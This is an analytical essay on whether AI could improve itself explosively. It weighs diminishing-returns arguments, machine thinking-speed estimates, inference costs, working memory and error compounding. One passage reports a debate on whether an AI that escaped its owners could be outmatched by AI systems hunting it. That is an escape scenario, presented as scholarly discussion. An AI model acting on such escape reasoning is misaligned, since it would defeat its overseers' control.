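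The novelist Ramez Naam used the theory of computation to argue for diminishing returns in two guest posts for the writer Charlie Stross. Hertling (2014) recommends the posts but disagrees with them in *the singularity is still closer than it appears*. Naam's example is chemistry. Modelling molecules is still hard, even though a dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, because the work grows much faster than the size of the problem. Even with the fastest and least accurate methods, doubling the size of the problem quadruples the work.

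Suppose the same is true of designing minds, so that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² units of work. Call the intelligence of the whole human team 1, and suppose that it has built a machine of intelligence 2. If the machine does 2 units of work, the best mind it can design has

N² = 2, so N = √2 ≈ 1.41,

which is about 71% of its own intelligence. Naam concludes that there would be no runaway.

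The calculation leaves out how long the designers work. By the same rule, the team needed 4 units of work to build the machine, which took four periods at 1 unit per period, but the machine gets only one period. The calculation also assumes that the machine starts from scratch, without access to its own design. The table shows the effect of changing either assumption while computing power stays fixed.

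| What the machine does | First successor | Second successor | Later successors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works for one period, starting afresh | 1.41 | 1.19 | Fall towards 1 |
| Works for four periods, starting afresh | 2.83 | 3.36 | Rise towards 4 |
| Works for one period, improving the latest design | 2.45 | 2.91 | Rise by about half a unit each, without limit |

In the last row, the machine has to do only the additional work, so going from 2 to N takes N² − 4. Intelligence then improves steadily, without running away or levelling off. In his second post, Naam assumes that an intelligence of 1 can build an intelligence of 2, which seems to match the middle row. In that row, each successor gains less than the one before, and the series levels off at four times the intelligence of the original team.

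All three rows start with a machine twice as intelligent as everybody who built it. In this example, Naam therefore assumes that an early machine out-thinks people, and disputes only what it could do next. Nobody has measured how the difficulty of designing minds actually grows. Hertling compares the whole question to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by multiplying several probabilities that nobody knows.

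### Gwern's reply

The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, finds Naam's model hard to make sense of, since the machine could "design" an equally intelligent one by copying itself. Gwern also answers a broader argument, which does apply to the first AGI. According to this argument, most problems worth solving become enormously harder as they grow, so even the best thinker can solve only slightly larger problems than the rest of us, gains only slightly more, and changes little in the long run.

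Gwern disputes each step. Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case, and people seldom need those. For example, finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a famous hard problem, but by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. Typical cases can also be much easier than the worst ones, and people can sometimes change the problem, for example by painting lines on a warehouse floor so that a robot that navigates badly does well enough.

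The next step leaves out how fast each thinker works. Complexity theory describes how work grows with the size of a problem and deliberately excludes the speed of the computer and the quality of the code, which can each make a large difference. How much extra speed helps depends on the problem. A machine a hundred times faster can handle problems ten times larger if work grows with the square of the size, but only six or seven more items if work doubles with every added item. The same arithmetic applies to Gwern's suggestion that a powerful AI could obtain more computing power. Greater speed and more computing power are therefore good replies to Naam if the work of designing minds grows as N², but they would help little if it grows exponentially, which Naam also thought possible.

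Gwern then argues that small advantages can bring large rewards. A shipping company that cuts its costs by 1% or 2% may have a big advantage over its rivals, because profit margins are only a few per cent. Small advantages also add up. Gwern estimates from the ratings of the chess program Komodo and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen that Komodo would win about 94% of single games between them and 99.8% of five-game matches, treating every draw as partly a win. Finally, even if one machine achieved little, there could be millions of copies of it.

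In competitions such as shipping and chess, being slightly better than the opponent is enough. A biologist looking for the cause of a disease has no opponent, and a slightly better biologist might still fail to find it. Gwern makes a good case that complexity theory puts no useful limit on AI, but we can't infer from this how much a better architecture would add.

### Chalmers and Thorstad

In a 2010 paper on the singularity, the philosopher David Chalmers considered diminishing returns as one of the structural obstacles to an intelligence explosion. Under the "proportionality thesis" he proposed, an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If so, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could build one 10% more intelligent again. Ten such steps would multiply intelligence by 2.6, and fifty would multiply it by 117.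 But if the first gain were still 10% and each later gain were a tenth smaller than the one before (9%, then 8.1%), intelligence would never reach three times its starting level.

Chalmers thought the gains would, if anything, grow. He argued that Alan Turing's abilities exceeded an average person's by a relatively small amount, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, so being intelligent is different from being good at designing intelligent machines.

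Thorstad puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts such extraordinary growth. He then argues that good ideas become harder to find because people find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling, but by 2014 each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. Thorstad thinks AI researchers, whether human or machine, would face the same problem.

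A single slow step can also limit how much a process speeds up. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, it becomes only about ten times faster. Better chips need energy, materials and factories, and transistors are already not much larger than atoms. Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much less than proportionately with hardware. The best chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

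The point about ideas has a partial answer in a model that economists use for research, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) sets out as

rate of progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the efficiency of the technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, and β, above 0, allows for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress is slower than exponential. But if AI systems do the research, doubling their efficiency also doubles the number that the same computers can run. L then grows in proportion to A, and the exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.3 and growth is faster than exponential, even though ideas keep getting harder to find. If β is 1.2 instead, the exponent is 0.6 and growth is slower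 than exponential.

So diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion. However, the model measures how efficiently AI systems work, and adding more researchers of the same quality might not produce a more intelligent one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* also shows that the most extreme kind of growth, towards infinity at a definite date, requires the time between improvements to shrink rapidly towards zero. If every new system took three months to train, that kind of growth would be impossible no matter how large each improvement was.

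Thorstad argues against the prospect of a machine at least as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He grants that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that takes us "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A machine that did science noticeably better than the best scientists could be well within that distance.

### Could today's designs be a local optimum?

In the comments on Ege Erdil's 2024 post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an engineer who works on AI chips argued that an AI that escaped from its owners would be no match for the AI systems hunting it, because they would have millions of times more computing power. Another commenter objected that this argument needed many extra assumptions about the world. The engineer agreed, and said he was implicitly assuming "diminishing returns on architectural complexity", so that a cleverer design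 could not make up for so much missing hardware. As evidence, he said that changes to the architecture of language models had made little difference to their scores, while larger models and more data had made a large one.

The commenter replied that researchers had tried only a small family of designs. If small changes to language models rarely help much, the present design may be a local optimum, better than anything close to it but perhaps much worse than something quite different. Centuries of improvements to candle wicks and waxes didn't show how bright a light bulb could be. The commenter thought that far better designs probably exist, because the brain seems to learn from much less data than a language model does. Another example was GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that couldn't do arithmetic reliably despite seeing a great deal of it in training.

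The arithmetic example is less convincing now, because later models became much better at arithmetic without abandoning the basic design. The point about learning from little data is stronger. A teenager becomes fluent in a language after hearing and reading a tiny fraction of the text that goes into a large model. This suggests much better methods of learning are possible, though it doesn't show that anyone is close to finding them.

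Hardware may help keep researchers near the same optimum. The engineer pointed out that graphics chips gain little from irregular networks like the brain's, in which most possible connections are missing. He guessed that chips built for such networks could run them about a hundred times faster. A promising design might therefore look poor until someone makes the right chip for it. His opponent thought an AI could find designs that suited existing chips if it did software research much faster than people.

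### The first AGI and its successors

Naam's calculation and the proportionality thesis matter only once machines are designing other machines. Thorstad's argument that ideas become harder to find also matters then, but that difficulty might delay the first AGI too.

Thorstad's points about hardware and slow steps do apply to the first AGI. Ten times the computing power might improve its conclusions only slightly. If a biologist spends a tenth of her time waiting for cells to grow, even an infinitely fast thinker could finish the same experiments at most ten times sooner. Both points limit the machine's lead over people, but being ten times faster would still put it well ahead.

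If the first AGI is a larger version of today's models, most of its lead over people would come from speed, copying and knowledge, so Hanson's argument does little to reduce that lead. But Hassabis may be right that AGI still needs better memory and a way to keep learning after training. In that case a new architecture would help produce the first AGI, and the change that raised its weakest abilities to human level might also improve abilities already far above that level.

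## Engineering estimates of thinking speed

Estimates of how much faster than a person a machine could think range from no faster to a million times faster. They differ so widely mainly because some authors compare the parts of a brain with the parts of a chip, while others measure how fast existing models produce output.

### Neurons and transistors

Even fast neurons fire only a hundred or a few hundred times a second, while a processor runs through about a billion cycles. For a neuron firing a hundred times a second, that is about ten million cycles per spike, but a cycle does much less than a spike. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at about 100 metres a second, and light in optical fibre travels about two million times faster.

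Yudkowsky and Soares allow for this in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that a transistor switches a billion times a second, that it takes a thousand switches in a row to do the work of one spike, and that a neuron manages a hundred spikes a second:

1,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000.

At that speed, a machine would get through a year of human thinking in about 53 minutes.

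The estimate covers only the number of sequential steps. Yudkowsky and Soares allow any number of transistors to work in parallel, in circuits built for the purpose. Their thousand steps cover the changing strength of a spike, but not the calculation that determines whether a neuron fires. They would be surprised if that calculation needed well over a thousand sequential steps, because biology tends to do things in parallel. They also admit that the simplest hard-wired version of such a brain couldn't learn.

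The figure is meant to illustrate what physics allows, so the slowness of existing AIs doesn't refute it. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to the speed of the first AGI, which will probably run on general-purpose AI chips shared with many other users.

### Erdil's objection

Ege Erdil, a researcher at the institute Epoch AI, argued in January 2024 that clock speeds are misleading. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he points out that no useful part of a language model's work takes a billionth of a second. On the A100, an AI chip from NVIDIA, just fetching a number from the nearest memory takes about 30 cycles. Multiplying two matrices, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if the chip is to work near its full capacity. A large model at the time might have had 100 layers with two multiplications in each,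 every one of which needed the result of the one before. That gives

100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per token,

or 50 tokens a second. The chip could serve many users during those 20 milliseconds, but it couldn't give any of them the next token sooner.

Erdil preferred to compare throughput. He put the brain at about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly the same as one H100, NVIDIA's best AI chip at the time, though the H100 uses 700 watts to the brain's 20. A leading model needed between 10¹¹ and 10¹² operations per token, so a brain's worth of computing could produce 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. He concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

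The post gives no source for the brain figure, and such estimates vary enormously. One commenter objected that the figure describes what the brain does internally, and that a more efficient process might reach the same conclusions with far fewer operations. Throughput is a good measure of how much thinking all the world's machines could do together. On Erdil's figures, matching everyone alive would take about eight billion H100s. But throughput doesn't measure how long one machine would take to finish one line of thought.

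Cost also partly explains the limit of 50 tokens a second. If each multiplication took Erdil's minimum of 4.5 microseconds, the 200 needed for each token would take 0.9 milliseconds, which allows about 1,100 tokens a second before counting any delay between chips. But at that speed the chips would be idle most of the time, so each token would cost much more.

### Measured speeds in 2026

The best models still run at about the speed Erdil estimated. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes 45 to 49 tokens a second, according to independent measurements in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives 52.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78.1 for a leading Chinese model. Chips improved a good deal in the two and a half years after Erdil's estimate, so developers have probably used most of the gain to make models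 better or cheaper.

Specialised hardware can run the same model much faster. Cerebras makes chips the size of a dinner plate that hold a model's parameters on the chip, which avoids fetching them from separate memory for every token. In May 2026, Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion parameters, running on these chips. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* reports that this was nearly seven times as fast as the next-fastest provider of the same model and more than 65 times as fast as the slowest.

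A quick typist writes perhaps one word a second, so a model producing 50 tokens a second writes tens of times faster than a person. Models read even faster than they write, because they can process a document's tokens in parallel but have to write one token at a time, since each depends on the last. In a 2026 comparison of GPT and Claude models, Epoch AI found that adding 10,000 tokens to a prompt delayed the start of the answer by 0.07 to 0.32 seconds within the range tested. A person reading 10 tokens a second would need about 17 minutes to read that many, so the models were roughly 3,000 to 14,000 times faster.

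That is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000, but only by coincidence. Their figure is for steps done in series, while the models read quickly by working in parallel. Reading a textbook once, quickly, may also not be equivalent to studying it. Still, a biologist who could read a long paper in a third of a second would have a real advantage, because biologists publish more than anyone can read.

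### Speed, size and cost

Erdil later worked out in detail why developers don't simply add chips until a model runs as fast as they like. In the simplest case, a model has to read all its parameters from memory to write a token. Spreading them over several chips makes this quicker, because each chip reads only its share, but the chips then have to combine their results several times in every layer. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, approximates the time per token as

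L × 4 × 2 µs × (√n − 1) + M / (n × B).

Here L is the number of layers, n is the number of chips, M is the size of the model in memory, and B is how fast one chip reads memory. The first part is the time spent communicating, with four exchanges per layer, and the second is the time spent reading. Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.3 terabytes a second. The formula then gives these speeds:

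| Chips | Communicating (ms) | Reading memory (ms) | Tokens per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.3 | 21.2 | 47 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 162 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 82 |

Beyond about 26 chips, adding more makes the model slower. In practice, engineers would connect hundreds of chips in a different pattern, so speed would fall more gradually, but buying more of this hardware still couldn't make the model arbitrarily fast.

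Larger models are also slower. In Erdil's calculation, speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model a hundred times larger runs about a tenth as fast. Measurements of Google's PaLM models fit this well. The 540-billion-parameter version was 67 times larger than the smallest and took eight times as long per token. Model speed rises only with the cube root of memory speed, so memory eight times as fast would double it. If the first AGI is much larger than today's models, it could therefore start out slower than they are.

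Developers can work around some of this. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Another technique is to guess several tokens ahead and have the large model check them all in one pass. This can double the speed at no extra cost, according to Epoch AI's summary of its paper *Inference Economics of Language Models*.

Customers can also pay for speed. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* describes engineers who happily paid six times the normal price to run Anthropic's Claude Opus at 2.5 times the normal speed. That is a steep price for a modest gain, but an AGI's work might easily be valuable enough to justify it.

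### How much faster could models run?

NVIDIA's Karu Sankaralingam, in *Serving Intelligence*, calculates that well-tuned systems of 128 chips could give a single user about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens a second with many current models. For Llama 3 70B he gets 2,100, nine times Erdil's maximum, probably because he assumes the chips can exchange results much faster. He thinks reaching 50,000 or 100,000 tokens a second would require new algorithms and more flexible hardware. These are calculations by an employee of a chip maker, but the Cerebras result shows speeds near 1,000 tokens a second are already practical for a very large model.

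A commenter on Erdil's 2024 post argues from power density that far higher speeds are possible. A desktop processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If it is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, whereas the brain gives off about 0.01. Chip designers usually turn extra power into speed by raising the clock rate. The commenter says the brain is nowhere near any physical limit on power, and expects its important computations to run many times faster once someone can run them in silicon.

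This is a good argument that biology hasn't reached the maximum speed of thought. It is less useful for predicting what an early AGI would do, because the brain is slow but very energy-efficient. By Erdil's figures, an H100 needs 35 times as much power as the brain to do the same amount of arithmetic. A machine that used enough power to think quickly might cost more to run than anyone would want to pay.

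The engineer in the same discussion imagined giving every connection in a network its own multiplying circuit, and estimated that such a machine could run about a million times faster than a brain. For a model with 175 billion parameters, it would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil objected that a single chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits, about as many as the brain has connections, would cover about two square kilometres. Light would take so long to cross it that its clock could tick only about 300,000 times a second, 300 times the engineer's figure for the brain. The engineer answered that he would divide the work among thousands of chips, each handling part of one layer. But he agreed that nobody would build the machine for ordinary work, since the same silicon earns more when many slower tasks share it.

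In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern starts with a task that took 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware at about 1,500 tokens a second, and lists ways to shorten it. Developers could train the model to reason in fewer words, remove parts of the network that contribute little, build its parameters permanently into a chip, and run that chip hotter with better cooling. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if combining these improvements cut the time to 10 milliseconds, a 150-fold gain. Nobody has combined them, and some might interfere with others or make the model worse. A model built into a chip would also be hard to update, a serious drawback while developers replace their best models every few months.

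### Capable but slow

The improvements Gwern describes take time to develop, so the first machine to match people at a task might do it more slowly. Some readers of Erdil's post doubted that this ever happens. One claimed that whenever AI has been able to do a task, it has done it far faster than humans.

Erdil used chess as a counterexample. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue was about as strong as the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it needed a supercomputer. Programs on ordinary computers were rated only about 2,400 to 2,500. Erdil argued that they could have matched the best players if given orders of magnitude more time per move. Yet people said that home computers couldn't yet beat the champion, not that they played superhuman chess very slowly. The claim that AI is always fast is therefore close to being true by definition.

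Another commenter doubted that extra time would have helped so much. Home computers had very little memory, and human players made better use of long thinking times because they examined fewer moves and chose them more carefully. Others pointed out that Erdil was imagining extra time only for the computer. His example depends on a guess about how those programs would have played, but its logic is sound, because a machine can have the ability to play well and still lack the speed.

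Erdil thinks there is some truth in the weaker claim that machines may quickly go from much slower than people to much faster, because the extra computing they need to match the best people tends to fall steeply. An AGI that took a month to do a person's week of work would be useful mainly as proof that the method worked. If its developers made it ten times faster, it would finish the same work in three days.

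### Tokens and thoughts

A commenter on the 2024 post calculated that a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce 18,000 lines of code an hour, easily a hundred times more than an average programmer. But programmers spend most of their time working out what to write, and models have to do that too. Current models reason in text before they answer, and can use thousands of tokens on a single step that a person would do in her head.

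GPT-6 Astra begins its answer after about 3 seconds on its lowest effort setting, but Artificial Analysis measured a wait of about 200 seconds on its highest, long enough to write some 9,000 tokens of reasoning at its usual speed. From the lowest setting to the highest, the average time per test task rises from 3.1 to 19.2 minutes, and the model's score rises from 43 to 57. Most of that improvement comes early, and moving from the second-highest setting to the highest doubles the time but adds only two points.

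Suppose that a person needs a minute for one step in an argument and a model needs 3,000 tokens. At 50 tokens a second, the model also takes a minute. At 1,000 tokens a second, it takes 3 seconds and is 20 times faster than the person. If a better model needs only 300 tokens for the step, it takes 6 seconds even at 50 tokens a second. Shorter reasoning can therefore speed up a model as much as a new chip does.

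The fairest comparison is probably how long people and machines take to solve the same problem. One commenter estimated that the models of early 2024 were 10 to 100 times faster than people on problems that both could solve. The estimate excludes problems the models couldn't solve, including most of the work that would make a machine an AGI. The commenter expected that future systems might search longer on difficult problems, and so be slower than people on those but still faster on easy ones.

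### What speed buys

As Thorstad pointed out, a single slow step limits how much a whole process can speed up. If f is the share of a project that consists of thinking, and thinking becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Take a biology project that lasts 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 of waiting for cells to grow. If thinking runs 100 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 0.8 but the 20 remain. The project takes 20.8 days, so it is 4.8 times faster, and no speed of thought could make it more than 5 times faster.

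| Share of thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

For half-experimental work, thinking 100 times faster is hardly better than thinking 10 times faster. In pure mathematics the difference could be large.

Cerebras' *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (2026) claims that the company's version of an OpenAI model writes 11 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In the company's own test on 2,500 difficult exam questions, however, the model finished only 7 times as fast. The two models may also have written different amounts, and Cerebras has an interest in the result, so this is only a rough illustration that faster writing may not speed up a whole task by the same factor.

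The calculation assumes that the other 20 days can't change, but a fast thinker might shorten them by planning better experiments and needing fewer, or by running several at once. A machine that thinks 100 times faster could also do 2,000 days' worth of thinking during 20 days of cell growth, perhaps enough to analyse every earlier experiment in the field and find a flaw in its own. That extra thinking wouldn't finish the project sooner, but it might improve the conclusions.

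In his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei repeats his figure of 10 to 100 times human speed for powerful AI, but gives no calculation for it. He adds that the physical world, or the software the AI uses, may limit this speed. He later says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than people, but imagines them taking only ten cognitive actions for each one a person takes. The range of 10 to 100 is plausible for writing and many office tasks, too low for reading, and too high for the hardest problems if a machine has to reason at great length about each step.

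### A fast mind and a better one

In a 1993 essay on the technological singularity, Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would ever arrive at a human insight. Speed alone doesn't make up for a missing ability. Even in a thousand years, a dog would probably not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, because it lacks the language and concepts to begin.

An AGI wouldn't be in the dog's position, since by definition it could do the intellectual work that people do. Extra time often helps people to reach better conclusions, for instance by letting them check their work or try another approach. Gwern suggests a simple way for a machine to do the same, which is to make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is

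1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%.

A machine 20 times faster than a person could make all 20 attempts in the time the person takes to make one. But it must also recognise the right answer, which is much easier for a formal proof than for a research proposal. More attempts also don't help if each one has no chance of success, as is the case for the dog.

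## Laboratory tests of working memory and error rates

A fast thinker can make many attempts at a problem, but it still has to remember the results of earlier attempts and notice when one has gone wrong. Psychologists have tested people on both abilities for decades, and researchers now give language models similar tests.

### How much people can hold in mind

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (George Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list and immediately repeated it. They could manage about nine binary digits, or about five words from a set of a thousand. A binary digit carries one bit of information and each of those words carries about ten, so people remembered about 9 bits from the digits and about 50 from the words. Miller concluded that the limit applies to the number of chunks, which are units that a person already knows and can recall as a whole.

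Seven is a generous figure, because people can rehearse a list silently or group its items. Nelson Cowan (2001), in *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, concentrated on experiments that made both tricks difficult, and put the limit at three to five chunks. In one kind of experiment, a person glances at N coloured squares and then says whether one of them has changed. If she remembers K of them, she knows the answer in K/N of the trials and has to guess in the rest. Guessing adds as many false alarms as lucky hits, so the difference between the two rates gives her capacity:

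K = N × (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

If someone sees eight squares, notices 65% of the changes, and wrongly reports a change in 15% of the trials where nothing changed, they have remembered 8 × (0.65 − 0.15) = 4 squares.

Practice can greatly raise this limit for familiar material. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) trained a student with an ordinary memory for digits. He was a keen runner and learned to hear groups of digits as race times. After about 230 hours of practice, he could repeat 79 digits, but when the experimenters switched to letters, he could repeat about six. He had acquired better content for one task without changing the architecture of his memory.

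Writing stretches the limit further, since a physicist with a notebook can finish a calculation hundreds of lines long. But she can still compare only a few lines at a time. Four ideas form 6 pairs and forty ideas form 780, so a mind that held forty at once could check far more combinations without going back to its notes. People with larger working memories also tend to do better on intelligence tests. The limit probably matters most in new research, where nobody has yet had enough practice with the unfamiliar material to group it into chunks.

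### Ten bits a second

Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister studied speed instead of capacity in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. According to *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), they surveyed tasks as different as typing, moving, perceiving and memorising, and found that people do all of them at roughly 10 bits a second. The rate measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second. A very fast typist, for example, types about ten characters a second, and each character of English carries only about one bit because readers can guess many of them.

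By the same measure, a language model writing 50 tokens a second (a token is usually a little shorter than a word) produces around 200 bits a second.

The human figure depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so the force of the keystroke isn't counted, even though the brain has to control it. Someone walking over rough ground makes many adjustments that a summary such as "she crossed the field" leaves out. The estimate therefore applies to deliberate choices and is a poor measure of how much the brain processes in total.

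Bits per second is also a poor measure of difficult thinking. Suppose a chess grandmaster spends ten minutes choosing one of 30 legal moves. Her choice carries about 5 bits, which works out to less than a hundredth of a bit per second. That is over a thousand times slower than the typist, even though the typist isn't thinking harder. The survey does suggest that faster input and output would not speed people up much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* makes this point about brain implants, where forming the next thought may take longer than transmitting it.

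### Long contexts

A language model's nearest counterpart to working memory is its context window, the text it can use at once. Windows of 100,000 tokens or more are common, and a model can look up any word in them exactly. Models therefore surpassed people long ago, at least in capacity.

Using all that text is harder. *NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) tested models by hiding one relevant sentence in a long text and asking a question that shared almost no words with it. The sentence might say that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question might be which character has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of such questions correctly with short texts, but 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score.

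Finding the relevant information is only part of the difficulty with long inputs. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) gave models problems in mathematics, programming and question answering, padded with irrelevant text. Even when the models could repeat all the relevant information perfectly, their performance fell by between 14% and 85% as the input grew, and it fell even when the padding was blank space. Asking a model to copy out the relevant facts before solving the problem helped somewhat, much as it helps a person to copy the key figures onto a clean page.

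Psychologists often test working memory with the n-back task, in which a person sees one letter after another and says whether each matches the letter n places earlier. *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) found that ChatGPT did worse as n rose from 1 to 3, as people do, and interpreted this as a sign of a similar limit on capacity. But all the letters were still in the model's context window. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) tested a range of open models and found that the weaker ones failed at least partly because they misunderstood the task or lost track of which task they were doing. They could push the best model to 10-back, which very few people could attempt.

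The models in these experiments are now old, and newer models have less of this weakness. Sinha and colleagues found that three of the largest models of 2025 were almost as accurate on the hundredth step of a simple task as on the first, if the record of earlier steps contained no mistakes. An early AGI will probably have a far larger working memory than any person for material it only has to look up. Its advantage is less certain when it has to combine many things at once, which is what Bensinger's argument about scientific insight requires.

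### One model with two kinds of memory

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal of each game by trial and error, and people can solve all the games. A model needs a harness to play, which is software that shows it each new screen, passes on its moves and manages what it remembers from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses.

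GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress the conversation when it becomes too long.

Those two scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, the maximum for the first and "high" for the second.

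| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The difference in settings hardly matters, because the gap is still 36 points when both are at maximum. The model did better with the second harness and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. On the games it solved both ways, it used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.7 times faster with the second harness. Under the Standard harness, it had presumably spent much of its effort working out again what it had worked out a few moves earlier.

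The harnesses differ in both the preserved reasoning and the compression, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. Still, memory is part of a mind's architecture, and changing only the memory around a finished model produced a large gain, which is some evidence against the view that improvements in architecture always add little. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI probably trained the model to work with its own memory features, in which case the second harness only restored what the Standard harness had removed. People also keep their own thoughts from one move to the next, so the second harness is arguably the fairer comparison with people. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks that a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness.

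The choice of harness can badly distort comparisons between models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had used the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra, with its better memory and at maximum effort, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize based the human figure on about 500 members of the public, using the median number of moves among those who finished each level. So Astra beat ordinary people at learning the rules of an unfamiliar game, a skill the best models had scored under 1% on six months earlier. But the games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most research.

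### How small errors add up

A mind with a perfect memory could still be unreliable. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is p^H, where p is the accuracy per step. Setting this equal to the required success rate s gives the earlier formula, H = ln(s) / ln(p). When errors are rare, ln(p) is almost exactly minus the error rate, so for s = 50% the formula becomes

H ≈ 0.69 / (error rate).

A model that fails a tenth as often can therefore manage a task ten times as long.

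Checking has the same effect as greater accuracy. Suppose a model still makes a mistake on 1% of steps, but notices and repairs nine in ten of them. The error rate that matters is then

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001,

and the chain grows from 69 steps to 693, just as if accuracy had risen from 99% to 99.9%. A programmer who runs a test after every change benefits in just this way, and so does a machine. The gain is smaller if the checker shares the blind spots of whoever did the work, because it will miss the same mistakes every time.

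People make many small errors and correct most of them. Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018), in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, found that volunteers copying sentences left about 1% of the characters wrong, after correcting several in every hundred as they went. At that rate, a typist would have an even chance of getting through 69 characters, or about a dozen words, without leaving a mistake. A typing error seldom ruins a letter. People get by despite their errors partly because most of what they do can tolerate a mistake or two, and this helps machines as well.

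### Execution experiments

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that required no outside knowledge or planning, so models could fail only through errors of execution. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stood for a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. But even the best of them, a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had the right total less than half the time after 15 turns. A model with constant accuracy would have to get about 4.5% of its steps wrong to do that badly. Instead, the error rate rose as the task went on.

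To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a record in which they controlled the share of mistakes. Even with a perfect record, accuracy was somewhat lower on the hundredth turn than on the first, which they attributed to the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as they added more mistakes to the record. A model learns during training to continue text in the most likely way, so after a page of bad arithmetic it may produce more bad arithmetic. Sinha and colleagues contrast this with people, who usually get better at a task by repeating it.

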